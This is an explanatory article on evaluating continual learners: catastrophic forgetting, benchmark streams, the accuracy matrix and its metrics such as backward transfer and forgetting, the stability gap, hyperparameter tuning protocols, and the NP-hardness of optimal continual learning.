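# Evaluating continual learners by re-testing them on all past tasks

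## What is continual learning, and why are learners re-tested on old tasks?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep learning while their data change. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) define it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. The stream is non-stationary because its distribution shifts over time, and learning incrementally means that new learning should add to old knowledge without overwriting it. Researchers usually score such a system by pausing its training at intervals and measuring its accuracy on every kind of problem it has met so far, including kinds it stopped training on long ago. This practice grew out of a failure of neural networks that is easiest to see by comparison with the ordinary case, where the data do not change.

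### Shuffled data and changing data

A network that reads handwritten digits is usually trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images (60,000 for training, 10,000 held back for testing), each with a label from 0 to 9. The network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns pixels into an answer. The training program first shuffles the training images. It then takes a small batch, perhaps 128 images, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times, a method called gradient descent. Shuffling matters because it makes each batch a small random sample of the whole collection, so if one step improves the 7s at the expense of the 4s, the 4s in the next batch pull the weights back.

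Now suppose the images arrive over several months and the camera slips, so that the digits are upright in the first month, tilted by 30 degrees in the second, then by 60, then by 90. (The example stops there because at 180 degrees a 6 looks like a 9, and similar images would have different correct answers.) The ordered sequence of data is the *stream*. Each stretch of it with its own inputs and correct answers is a *task*, so "digits rotated by 30 degrees" is one task. The program can still shuffle images within a month but not across months, because the upright images are gone by the second month.

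What most papers call a task is a "context" in *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) and a "study session" in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017). Data can also change gradually, with no boundary between tasks, as when a camera slips by a fraction of a degree a day. Researchers call this case task-free continual learning. Most experiments keep sharp boundaries, which make the effects easier to isolate but are less realistic.

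Practitioners in industry tend to store all the data and retrain the whole network on it from scratch, which van de Ven and colleagues note takes a great deal of computation. Sometimes this isn't possible. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) describe a hospital that refines a diagnostic system on its own patients, while the records used to train the original system may not leave the hospital that collected them. They also describe a Mars rover that adapts to looser soil and must still be able to drive on the old terrain.

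### Why new training overwrites old abilities

At the end of the first month, the weights give a low loss on upright digits, $L_1$. In the second month, the goal is to make $L_1 + L_2$ low, where $L_2$ is the loss on tilted digits, but the program has only tilted digits and can compute only $L_2$. Every step therefore follows the gradient of $L_2$, regardless of its effect on $L_1$. For example, weights that helped to detect the vertical stroke of an upright 1 may change because they now raise $L_2$. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, draw this as a path that runs downhill on the second task's loss landscape and, as a side effect, climbs out of the valley on the first task's.

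Their drawing also marks another end point, where both losses are low. Such points are probably common in large networks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) argues that many different settings of the weights give the same performance, so some solution to the new task is likely to lie close to the old one. The same network also learns both tasks when it trains on them mixed together, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data, not from a lack of capacity. Researchers use the term *catastrophic forgetting* for this rapid and drastic loss of what a network had learned, caused by training on something new.

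Some learners forget even more than neural networks do. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that a learner with a convex loss, roughly one with a single minimum, reaches the same solution after the second task wherever it started. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier with a convex loss, therefore keeps nothing from its first task. It gets old examples right only where the two tasks happen to be similar.

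### How forgetting became the field's main problem

Neural network researchers in the 1980s expected new training to interfere somewhat with what a network had already learned. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the interference would be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on older knowledge would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with arithmetic. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, their network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, then trained on the 17 that contain a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. The score was 1% by round 10 and 0% by round 15.

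Humans forget more gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found in an earlier experiment where people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The word "catastrophic" marks this contrast. French attributed catastrophic forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights. Those shared weights also let the network generalise to inputs it has never seen, so researchers could not simply remove the cause.

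Work on the problem continued through the 1990s and then lapsed. In 2013 Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that it had received little attention since the revival of deep learning in 2006. They trained networks on an old task until the error stopped improving, switched to a new task, and tracked the error on both. Across three pairs of tasks, dropout (a technique that switches off random units during training) gave the best trade-off between remembering the old task and learning the new one. Three years later Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on a long series of scrambled digit tasks, where earlier methods had managed at most two, and then on ten Atari games. Several similar methods followed.

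In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) go back to Sebastian Thrun's definition of lifelong learning from the 1990s, under which knowledge from the first N tasks should help with the next one, but performance on the old tasks may decline. Later researchers made preserving accumulated knowledge a goal in its own right, and with deep learning most of the effort went into preventing its loss. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the typical aim as learning things one by one and behaving as if one had seen them all at once.

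### Making a stream out of a fixed dataset

Natural streams with clean labels are hard to find, so researchers usually make one from an existing dataset, for example by transforming its images. Permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels at random, using one rearrangement for all the images in a task and a new one for each task. The images look like noise to a person, but for a network that treats each pixel as a separate input, every task is exactly as hard as the original. Rotated MNIST also transforms the images, rotating them as a slipping camera would.

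The other way is to split one dataset's classes into separate tasks. Split MNIST, which Zenke and colleagues introduced, has five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class.

These constructions give the experimenter full control. They also allow joint training, in which one model trains on all the tasks at once and its performance serves as a ceiling for comparison. But they may not resemble real problems. Farquhar and Gal object that Permuted MNIST corresponds to a Mars rover whose sensors have all been randomly rewired, whereas real new situations tend to look confusingly like old ones. According to the 2022 article by van de Ven and colleagues, Permuted MNIST has since fallen out of favour as too artificial, and datasets split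 by class have replaced it.

### Three set-ups

Experimenters can use the same stream of tasks to test a learner on different questions. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts these questions by what information the learner is given at test time about which task an item comes from. Split MNIST illustrates how the scenarios differ.

In *task-incremental* learning, the tester specifies which task each test example belongs to. If the task is to distinguish 0s from 1s, the network only has to choose between those two digits. Similarly, a person who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument they are playing.

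In *domain-incremental* learning, the kind of question stays the same while the inputs change, and the network isn't told which task an input comes from. On Split MNIST, the network has to classify each digit as even or odd, whichever pair it came from. The slipping camera is another example, because the answer is always a digit from 0 to 9 and the network isn't told the angle. An everyday example is driving in different kinds of weather.

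In *class-incremental* learning, the list of possible answers grows with each task. The network must eventually choose among all ten digits, so it has to tell a 1 from a 2 even though the two never appeared in the same task.

### Stability, plasticity and the remedies

*Stability* is how well a learner keeps its performance on old tasks while it trains on new ones. *Plasticity* is its ability to learn new tasks well and quickly. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed this with a crude penalty that held every weight near its old value with equal force. The network forgot much less of the first task, but it could not learn the second properly.

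Most remedies belong to a few families. *Replay* mixes stored or artificially generated examples of old tasks into the new training data, so that the gradient again carries some information about the old loss. A second family makes the crude penalty selective. Elastic weight consolidation, the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, trains on a new task B after an old task A by minimising

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

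where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is the value it had at the end of task A, $F_i$ estimates how much the loss on A would suffer if that weight moved, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new. Weights that matter to A sit on stiff springs, and the rest can move. A third approach gives each task *separate parameters*, at the limit a whole network of its own. Forgetting is then impossible, but the learner must know which task it faces, and either the model grows with every task or each task gets a smaller share of it. (There are other approaches, such as penalising changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights.)

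In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues tested these remedies on Split CIFAR-100 in all three set-ups. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over the ten tasks.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Separate network per task | 76.8 | – | – |
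| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The 7.7 in the top row is about what a network would get if it scored 77% on the last task and zero on the other nine. The weight penalty barely improves on this. Replay does far better, but it uses a generous memory of 100 images per class, a fifth of the training data. When the tester names the task, nearly every method works, and simply using ten small networks slightly beats both of the more sophisticated methods in the table.

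These rankings depend a lot on the stream of tasks. On the domain-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% accuracy with elastic weight consolidation and 78.5% with plain training. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on permuted and rotated digits in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The penalty again reduced forgetting significantly but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

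### Why test the old tasks?

Continual learners are re-tested on old tasks because a test on current data would not detect the loss of old abilities. McCloskey and Cohen had already re-tested their network on the ones addition facts after training it on the twos. In the Split MNIST experiment of Zenke and colleagues, a plain network and a network with protected weights both scored close to 100% on 2s and 3s right after training on them, and only their scores on the earlier 0s and 1s differed. By the end of training on all the digit pairs, the plain network had dropped to chance on the first two pairs, while the protected network had lost little accuracy.

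In the Atari experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the agent on all ten games at regular intervals, without letting it train during the tests. They capped each game's score at 1, the level of a human player, so the highest possible total was 10. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time.

Van de Ven and Tolias define the problem so that the learner must "solve tasks so far" in each of their three set-ups. This assumes that someone still wants the old tasks solved. The assumption may well hold for the Mars rover, which could have to drive back over old ground. For the slipping camera, it holds only if upright digits appear again.

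## How is the re-test run and scored?

Re-testing a continual learner on all past tasks produces a table of accuracies, and nearly every score for the learner is an average over some of the table's entries. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) presented the table along with three scores in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They observed that most earlier papers had reported only the average performance across all tasks. A low average alone doesn't show whether the learner forgot its old tasks or never learned them properly.

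### Filling the accuracy matrix

The experimenter first sets aside labelled test data from each task and never trains the learner on it. The learner then trains on task 1, and the experimenter freezes the weights, measures accuracy on task 1's test data and records it as $R(1,1)$. Training resumes from the same weights on task 2, after which the experimenter tests the learner on both tasks and records $R(2,1)$ and $R(2,2)$. This continues to the last task, $T$, with $R(i,j)$ being the accuracy on task $j$ after training through task $i$. The weights stay frozen during each test because a learner that trained on the test items would relearn its old tasks, and the scores would no longer measure how well it had retained them.

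Each row of the finished matrix gives the learner's accuracy on the tested tasks at one point in the stream, and each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over the rest of the stream. The diagonal entry $R(i,i)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ just after the learner finished training on it.

A stream of $T$ tasks takes $1 + 2 + \dots + T = T(T+1)/2$ tests, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks take 55 tests, and 100 tasks take 5,050. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also tested the tasks the learner had not reached yet, which makes the matrix of results square, so each run on their 20-task streams took 400 tests instead of 210.

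The experimenter also needs labelled data from every old task, even when the learner is not allowed to keep any. For the diagnostic system that moves to a second hospital, someone at the first hospital would have to run the old test, because the records are not allowed to leave that hospital.

The entries also depend on which answers the network may choose from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls the task-incremental version of the test *multi-head* and the class-incremental version *single-head*. It prefers the single-head test, because in a multi-head test with one class per task, the network would have only one answer to choose from. But a single-head test gets harder as the stream goes on because the list of possible answers grows, which causes some of the fall in accuracy down a column of the matrix. On Split MNIST, an image of a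 0 has one rival answer in the first row and nine in the fifth, so the accuracy of guessing falls from 50% to 10%.

### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Here is an invented example with two learners and three tasks. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| After training on | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, task 3 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | – | – | 92 | – | – |
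| Task 2 | 85 | 80 | – | 50 | 93 | – |
| Task 3 | 82 | 78 | 72 | 35 | 55 | 95 |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(T,i)$$

Learner A gets $(82+78+72)/3 = 77.3$ and learner B gets $(35+55+95)/3 = 61.7$. Every task has equal weight, however long ago the learner was trained on it.

*Backward transfer* is the average change on each old task since the learner finished training on it:

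$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,i) - R(i,i)\big)$$

The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. For A the changes are −8 and −2, so backward transfer is −5. For B they are −57 and −38, which gives −47.5. A positive value would mean later training had improved performance on the old tasks, which can happen when tasks are related.

B is nevertheless the better learner of new material. The mean of the diagonal, that is, the mean accuracy on each task just after learning it, is 93.3 for B and 80.7 for A. A little algebra connects the three numbers:

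$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(i,i) + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

For B this is $93.3 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 47.5 = 61.7$. Average accuracy combines how well the learner learned with how much it lost afterwards, and B's losses outweigh its lead in learning. The ranking is reversed on the current task alone, where B scores 95 and A scores 72.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest that if two models have similar average accuracy, the one with larger backward and forward transfer is preferable. But by the same formula, if average accuracy is equal, a learner with better backward transfer must have had lower accuracy on its tasks when it first learned them. The backward-transfer part of the rule therefore has the odd effect of favoring a learner that learned less at first but retained more of it.

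### Averaging over the whole run

Average accuracy uses only the last row, so two learners that end in the same place get the same score even if one of them did badly for most of the stream. *Average incremental accuracy* takes the earlier rows into account. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, it is the mean of the average accuracies at every stage:

$$\text{AIA} = \frac{\text{ACC}_1 + \text{ACC}_2 + \dots + \text{ACC}_T}{T}$$

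where $\text{ACC}_t$ is the mean accuracy on tasks 1 to $t$ just after training on task $t$.

Learner A's stage averages are 90, 82.5 and 77.3, with a mean of 83.3. B's are 92, 71.5 and 61.7, with a mean of 75.1. A still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 15.7 points to 8.2 because the mean includes the early stages, when B had not yet forgotten much.

This score gives earlier tasks more weight. Task 1 makes up all of the first stage's average, half of the second's and a third of the third's, so in a three-task stream it carries 61% of the total weight and the last task carries 11%. With ten tasks, the shares are 29% and 1%. A learner that does very well on the first task, before any continual learning has taken place, therefore keeps an advantage in the final score.

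### Forgetting from the peak, and failure to learn

Chaudhry and colleagues objected to measuring loss from the accuracy just after learning. Suppose that accuracy on task 1 is 70% after training on it, rises to 80% after task 2, and then falls to 60% and 50%. Backward transfer compares 50 with 70 and records a loss of 20 points, as if the rise to 80 had never happened. Their *forgetting measure* starts from the best accuracy that the learner ever had on the task:

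$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k} R(l,j) - R(k,j)\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks so far. In this case it gives 30 points. Learners A and B never improve on an old task, so for them the measure gives 5 and 47.5, the same numbers as backward transfer with the sign changed. It can never come out lower than that. One drawback is that the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one, so on a long stream the measure can show a little forgetting where nothing has changed except the noise.

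Their second score covers the opposite failure. *Intransigence* is a learner's inability to learn a new task, measured against a reference model that trains on the data of all tasks up to $k$ at once:

$$I_k = a_k^{*} - R(k,k)$$

where $a_k^{*}$ is the reference model's accuracy on task $k$. If joint training reached 94% on task 3 in the example, A's intransigence there would be 22 points and B's would be −1. Chaudhry and colleagues expected the two scores to pull against each other, as stability and plasticity do. The price of the second score is an extra model to train at each stage, though they allow a cheaper approximation where that costs too much.

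Later papers use "forgetting" for slightly different quantities. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, credit their average forgetting to Chaudhry and colleagues, but they measure the drop from the accuracy just after learning a task, not from its peak, so their score is backward transfer with the sign changed. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that counts any improvement on an old task as zero. If one of two old tasks gains 10 points and the other loses 10, backward transfer is 0, but forgetting under this version is 5 points. Both measures are valid, but the first is a net change and the second counts only losses, so a reader comparing figures from two papers has to check which one each paper used.

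### Forward transfer has several meanings

The disagreement is worse for *forward transfer*, the help that earlier learning gives with a later task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it before any training on the later task:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big(R(i-1,i) - b_i\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is the accuracy of an untrained network with random weights. Only this score requires the tests on future tasks. Suppose the tasks are rotated digits, and learner A gets 60% on task 2 before training on it, while an untrained network gets 10%. Task 2 then contributes +50.

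Wang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for forward transfer but use a different formula. They take the learner's accuracy *after* training on the task and subtract the accuracy of a fresh model trained on that task alone. Learner A reached 80% on task 2, so if a fresh model would have reached 92%, task 2 contributes −12. A's forward transfer on this task is therefore strongly positive by one definition and negative by the other. The two results are compatible because A had a useful head start but still ended up worse than the fresh model, perhaps because a penalty on weight changes limited its learning.

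Chaudhry and colleagues treat negative intransigence as positive forward transfer, so they compare the learner with a jointly trained model. Pan and colleagues use a measure of forward transfer from reinforcement-learning benchmarks, which compares the area under the learning curve during training on a task with the same area for a learner trained only on that task. A learner therefore scores higher for learning quickly as well as for reaching a high final level.

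### The version for agents that act

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn in an environment, so there are no labelled images to hold back for testing. Instead, the tester lets the agent play some episodes of each task and records the return, the sum of rewards in an episode. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a software package of benchmarks for such agents, pauses training at fixed intervals, which are 250,000 steps on the game benchmarks Atari and Procgen. At each pause, the agent plays ten episodes of every task in the stream, including those it has not reached. *CORA* averages the returns and then smooths them over 20 successive pauses.

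For agents that play games, the equivalent of held-out data is a new level. Procgen generates levels at random, so the agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on levels drawn from the full range it can produce. The Atari games are deterministic, so the agents were tested in the same environment they trained in. A good Atari score therefore shows that an agent still has the skill, but not that the skill would carry over to a new situation.

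Returns also need a common scale, since one game may pay out thousands of points and another only ten. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had dealt with this by capping each Atari game at the human level. Powers and colleagues instead divide the drop in return on task $i$ by the largest return the agent ever had on it:

$$F_{i,j} = \frac{10}{|r_i^{\max}|}\,\max_{k<j}\big(r_i(k) - r_i(j)\big)$$

where $r_i(j)$ is the return on task $i$ at the end of training on task $j$, and the factor of 10 is only for readability. Summarised over six Atari games, forgetting was 5.6 for a plain agent, 1.1 for CLEAR, an agent with replay, and 0.7 for one with elastic weight consolidation.

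On the six Procgen games, CLEAR had the lowest forgetting of the five agents, at 0.7. But it never learned one of the games, which the other agents did learn, so it had no skill to forget there. The same problem affects the household tasks in the package, where all the agents earned little reward. Powers and colleagues call the forgetting and transfer scores less meaningful on those tasks. A forgetting score is hard to interpret without the learning curves.

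To measure forward transfer, the researchers compare the agent before it trains on a task with an untrained agent, as in the 2017 definition. They considered comparison with a separately trained agent more accurate, but it would have roughly doubled the computation. They also concede that an agent working in the real world would not stop for tests. Here it can, because the environments are simulated and an experimenter can halt one task and start another.

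### Tests between the task changes

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that the matrix can have more rows than tasks if the experimenter tests more often, up to one row for every training example. Few researchers did this until De Lange and colleagues tested their learners after every training step and found large drops in performance that tests at the end of each task do not detect.

The main experiments used replay on four streams. The longest, Split-MiniImagenet, divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes, with about 200 training steps per task. Each step mixed 128 new images with 128 old ones from a memory of 10,000. The researchers chose the training settings with the best average accuracy, to show replay at its best, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

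The step-by-step tests showed that accuracy on the first task plunged at the start of each new task and then partly recovered before the task ended. Tests at the usual points showed only moderate declines. De Lange and colleagues named this drop and recovery the *stability gap*. They measure it by taking the lowest accuracy on each old task since the learner finished training on it, and averaging these minima. On Split-MiniImagenet, the ordinary average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but the average minimum was 0.5%, so accuracy on nearly all the old tasks had at some point fallen close to zero.

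The result depends on how often one tests. On Split MNIST, the average minimum accuracy was 73.0% when testing at every step, 77.4% every ten steps and 91.3% every hundred. On a stream made from CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, testing every hundred steps completely missed one task's fall to zero in two of five runs.

The drops were larger when consecutive tasks differed more. Using three tasks of rotated digits, the researchers increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees. Final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

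They attribute the gap to the gradients at the moment of the switch. When a new task begins, the network has already fitted the stored old examples, so the gradient of their loss is close to zero. The new task's gradient is large, and for the first few steps it determines almost all of the change in the weights. The stored examples produce a gradient strong enough to counter it only after their loss has risen, and the network then relearns what it has just lost. Elastic weight consolidation has the same weakness, because its penalty on weight $i$ has the gradient $\lambda F_i (w_i - a_i)$, which is zero at the first step, when every weight is still at its old value. Experiments with this method and several others also showed the gap. With replay, it persisted even when the memory held every example seen so far, though the drop was smaller. Methods that give each task its own fixed parameters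 cannot have a gap, because the parameters used for old tasks don't change.

How much a temporary drop in performance during training matters depends on when people use the system. If it trains offline and returns to service afterwards, the test at the end of the task measures the performance its users will get. A robot that keeps working while it learns would perform worst just after its surroundings changed. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the data stream could cause such drops on purpose.

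Testing at every step takes a lot of computation. Split MNIST has about 500 training steps per task, so it requires about 500 times as many tests as testing once per task. De Lange and colleagues reduced the computation by using 1,000 test images per task, which gave nearly the same results as the full test sets. With 100 images the estimates were noisier, and the average minimum on Split MNIST was 69.4% instead of 72.3%. They also suggest testing a snapshot of the network on a separate processor while the learner continues training.

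### Choosing the settings on a different stream

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the step size, the number of passes over the data, or the strength $\lambda$ of a weight penalty. Experimenters usually choose them by running the learner through the whole stream many times with different settings and keeping the best. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) and De Lange and colleagues both did this. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody could do this in a real application, because it requires data from all future tasks before the learner starts the first one. They also found that many studies tune on the test data instead of a separate validation set. The reported accuracy then measures how well a method can do on a stream after someone has already found the best settings for it.

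Cha and Cho propose a protocol with two phases. In the first, the experimenter builds a stream of tasks from one dataset, tries 30 random combinations of settings on it, each with five different orders of the classes, and keeps the combination with the best result. In the second, the learner starts afresh with these settings on a stream from a different dataset, with the same number of tasks and classes per task. Only the result of the second phase counts as the score. They ran more than 8,000 experiments this way on class-incremental learning.

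One comparison used two sets of 100 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. The sets had no classes in common, and each formed a stream of ten tasks. The table gives the mean accuracy over stages (a version of average incremental accuracy) and the final accuracy, in per cent, for the six best methods. DER, FOSTER and MEMO enlarge the network as tasks arrive, and the other three are older methods that keep its size fixed.

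| Method | Mean over stages, tuning stream | Mean over stages, new stream | Final, tuning stream | Final, new stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 72.9 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| FOSTER | 72.0 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| MEMO | 71.3 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| WA | 69.5 | 72.9 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| PODNet | 68.7 | 71.8 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| BiC | 67.3 | 71.8 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

FOSTER drops from second place to sixth by mean accuracy over stages, behind three methods that it was supposed to have surpassed. Cha and Cho conclude from such results that the field has greatly overestimated its recent methods. The drop is smaller by final accuracy, where FOSTER only falls from second to third, and it and MEMO still beat the three older methods. The standard deviations on the new stream are mostly between one and two points, so the order in the middle of the table is also uncertain. DER comes first in every column,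 although its network grows with each task. Another recent method, BEEF, is missing from the table because its training broke down for some random seeds.

A method's ranking can change between two streams because of its tuning or because it suits one set of classes better. The experiments with pretrained networks separate these causes more clearly. With its published settings, the method EASE came second of six on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. With settings chosen on the birds, it came last on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of objects, with a final accuracy of 62.0% against 79.6% for the best method, RanPAC. Cha and Cho also tested EASE on one half of the ImageNet-R classes, in 20 tasks. It reached 75.2% with settings chosen on the other half of ImageNet-R and 67.2% with settings chosen on the birds. The learner and test stream were the same both times, so the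 eight-point difference comes from the settings. For RanPAC the difference was under two points.

EASE does well if the experimenter can tune it on data similar to the data to come, a condition the usual protocol doesn't reveal. The two-phase protocol also requires a guess about how similar the tuning data should be to the real stream, so Cha and Cho report results for both similar and dissimilar pairs. Their results also show that even a robust method can fail badly. With settings chosen on ImageNet-R, RanPAC's final accuracy on a 20-task stream of hard photographs averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five class orders. Its mean accuracy over stages was 67.7%, which on its own gives almost no sign of this instability.

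### Current use

The matrix and its two averages were still in common use in 2026. In *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fill the same table and report the mean of its last row (the final average) and the mean over all stages, which they call "commonly used" measures. Their learners start from large pretrained models, and the table's entries range from accuracy on images to the success rate of a robot arm that follows spoken-style instructions, such as placing a bowl. On one set of ten manipulation tasks, their method had a final average of 83.1% and a mean over stages of 81.6%. It led the best rival without replay by 49.5 points on the final average and 37.5 on the mean over stages, the same kind of difference as between learners A and B.

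Yan and colleagues change the stream by letting about half of the classes or actions reappear in later sessions, as they would in ordinary experience, which blurs the boundaries between tasks. A later test on an early session then covers some material the learner has practised again since, so a high score in that column no longer comes from retention alone.

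## What kind of learner does the re-test favour?

The re-test favours a learner that does fairly well on everything it has ever been trained on, because average accuracy gives every past task the same weight. Suppose that someone will ask the learner one more question after training, and let $p_i$ be the chance that the question comes from task $i$. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\,R(T,i)$$

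If every $p_i$ equals $1/T$, this is average accuracy. The score is therefore the learner's expected accuracy when the next question comes from a past task chosen uniformly at random. A task that lasted one day counts as much as one that lasted a year, and tasks the learner hasn't seen yet don't count. For the slipping camera, the score after four months is the expected accuracy for a user whose next image is equally likely to be tilted by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, although the camera now produces only images tilted by 90 degrees.

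Researchers seldom say that their aim is a learner that remembers everything. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that testing a digit classifier on every earlier rotation of the digits implicitly sets it the goal "to learn about and remember everything in the past". They think the metric may emphasise memory more than necessary.

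The field's definitions don't specify how much each task should count either. Under Chen and Liu's definition, which Mundt and colleagues compare with Thrun's, the learner usually tries to do well on the newest task, but it maintains its knowledge so that it could optimise its performance on any task by treating the rest as earlier ones. That is a reason to keep old knowledge, but it doesn't imply that every old task matters equally.

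### Changing the weights

Learners A and B from the earlier example finished with accuracies of 82, 78 and 72 (A) and 35, 55 and 95 (B) on the three tasks. Give the newest task a weight of $w$ and split the rest equally between the two older ones. The scores become

$$\text{A: } 72w + 80(1-w) = 80 - 8w \qquad \text{B: } 95w + 45(1-w) = 45 + 50w$$

| Weight on the newest task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
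| 1/3 (average accuracy) | 77.3 | 61.7 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.6 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| 0.8 | 73.6 | 85.0 |
| 1 (newest task only) | 72.0 | 95.0 |

B does better than A when $w$ exceeds $35/58$, or about 0.60. Someone who expects four out of five questions to come from the current task should therefore choose B, even though its average accuracy is more than 15 points lower. A is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what the questions will be, since its accuracy is at least 72% on every task and B's can be as low as 35%.

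Weighting all tasks equally favours retention more strongly as the stream gets longer. With $T$ tasks, a gain of $g$ points on the newest task adds $g/T$ to average accuracy, and a loss of one point on every older task subtracts $(T-1)/T$. To offset that loss, the learner has to gain $T-1$ points on the newest task, which is 9 points with ten tasks and 99 with a hundred.

### What a perfect record requires

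Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, work out what a learner would need to satisfy a strict version of this objective, in which a pass mark replaces the average. For example, a setting of the weights might pass a task if its mean loss on that task's data is at most $\varepsilon$. An *optimal* learner passes every task so far, at every point in the stream, for any sequence of tasks from some permitted collection. This differs from having the highest average. With a pass mark of 75% accuracy, learner A fails because it scores 72% on task 3.

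The learner carries two things from one task to the next: its weights $\theta$ and any extra information it chooses to keep, such as stored examples or the importance estimates $F_i$ of elastic weight consolidation. Let $\text{SAT}_t$ be the set of all weight settings that pass task $t$. After $t$ tasks, an optimal learner must have

$$\theta_t \in \text{SAT}_1 \cap \text{SAT}_2 \cap \dots \cap \text{SAT}_t$$

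A toy example shows why this takes memory. Suppose a learner has only ten possible settings, numbered 1 to 10. Settings 1 to 6 pass task 1, and the learner picks setting 3. Settings 5 to 8 pass task 2, so to pass both it has to move to 5 or 6. But if it remembers only that it was at 3, it can't tell 5 and 6 from 7 and 8, which fail task 1. It needed to remember all the settings that passed task 1, including the ones it wasn't using.

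The general theorem follows the same idea. Settings that pass exactly the same tasks are interchangeable, so the learner needs only one from each group. The learner has *perfect memory* if it can reconstruct, from what it carries forward, at least one member of every group that has passed all the tasks so far. If it has lost a group that still qualifies, there may be a later series of tasks that only that group can pass, and the learner would then have no correct setting to move to.

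This argument assumes that the permitted collection contains such a series for every group, and that the learner's reconstructed set includes only settings that still qualify and never grows. If the permitted tasks are restricted enough, the learner can use less memory. Keeping all the old data would suffice, but a more compact record might too.

The other theorem shows that optimal continual learning can be computationally hard. If a procedure finds a setting in the overlap whenever one exists, we can also use it to decide whether one exists, by running it and checking its answer against each task. Finding a setting is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. That decision is NP-complete for some families of sets. Knoblauch and colleagues name two, polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and tropical hypersurfaces (roughly, the creases in a surface made by taking the maximum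 of several linear functions). This makes optimal continual learning *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

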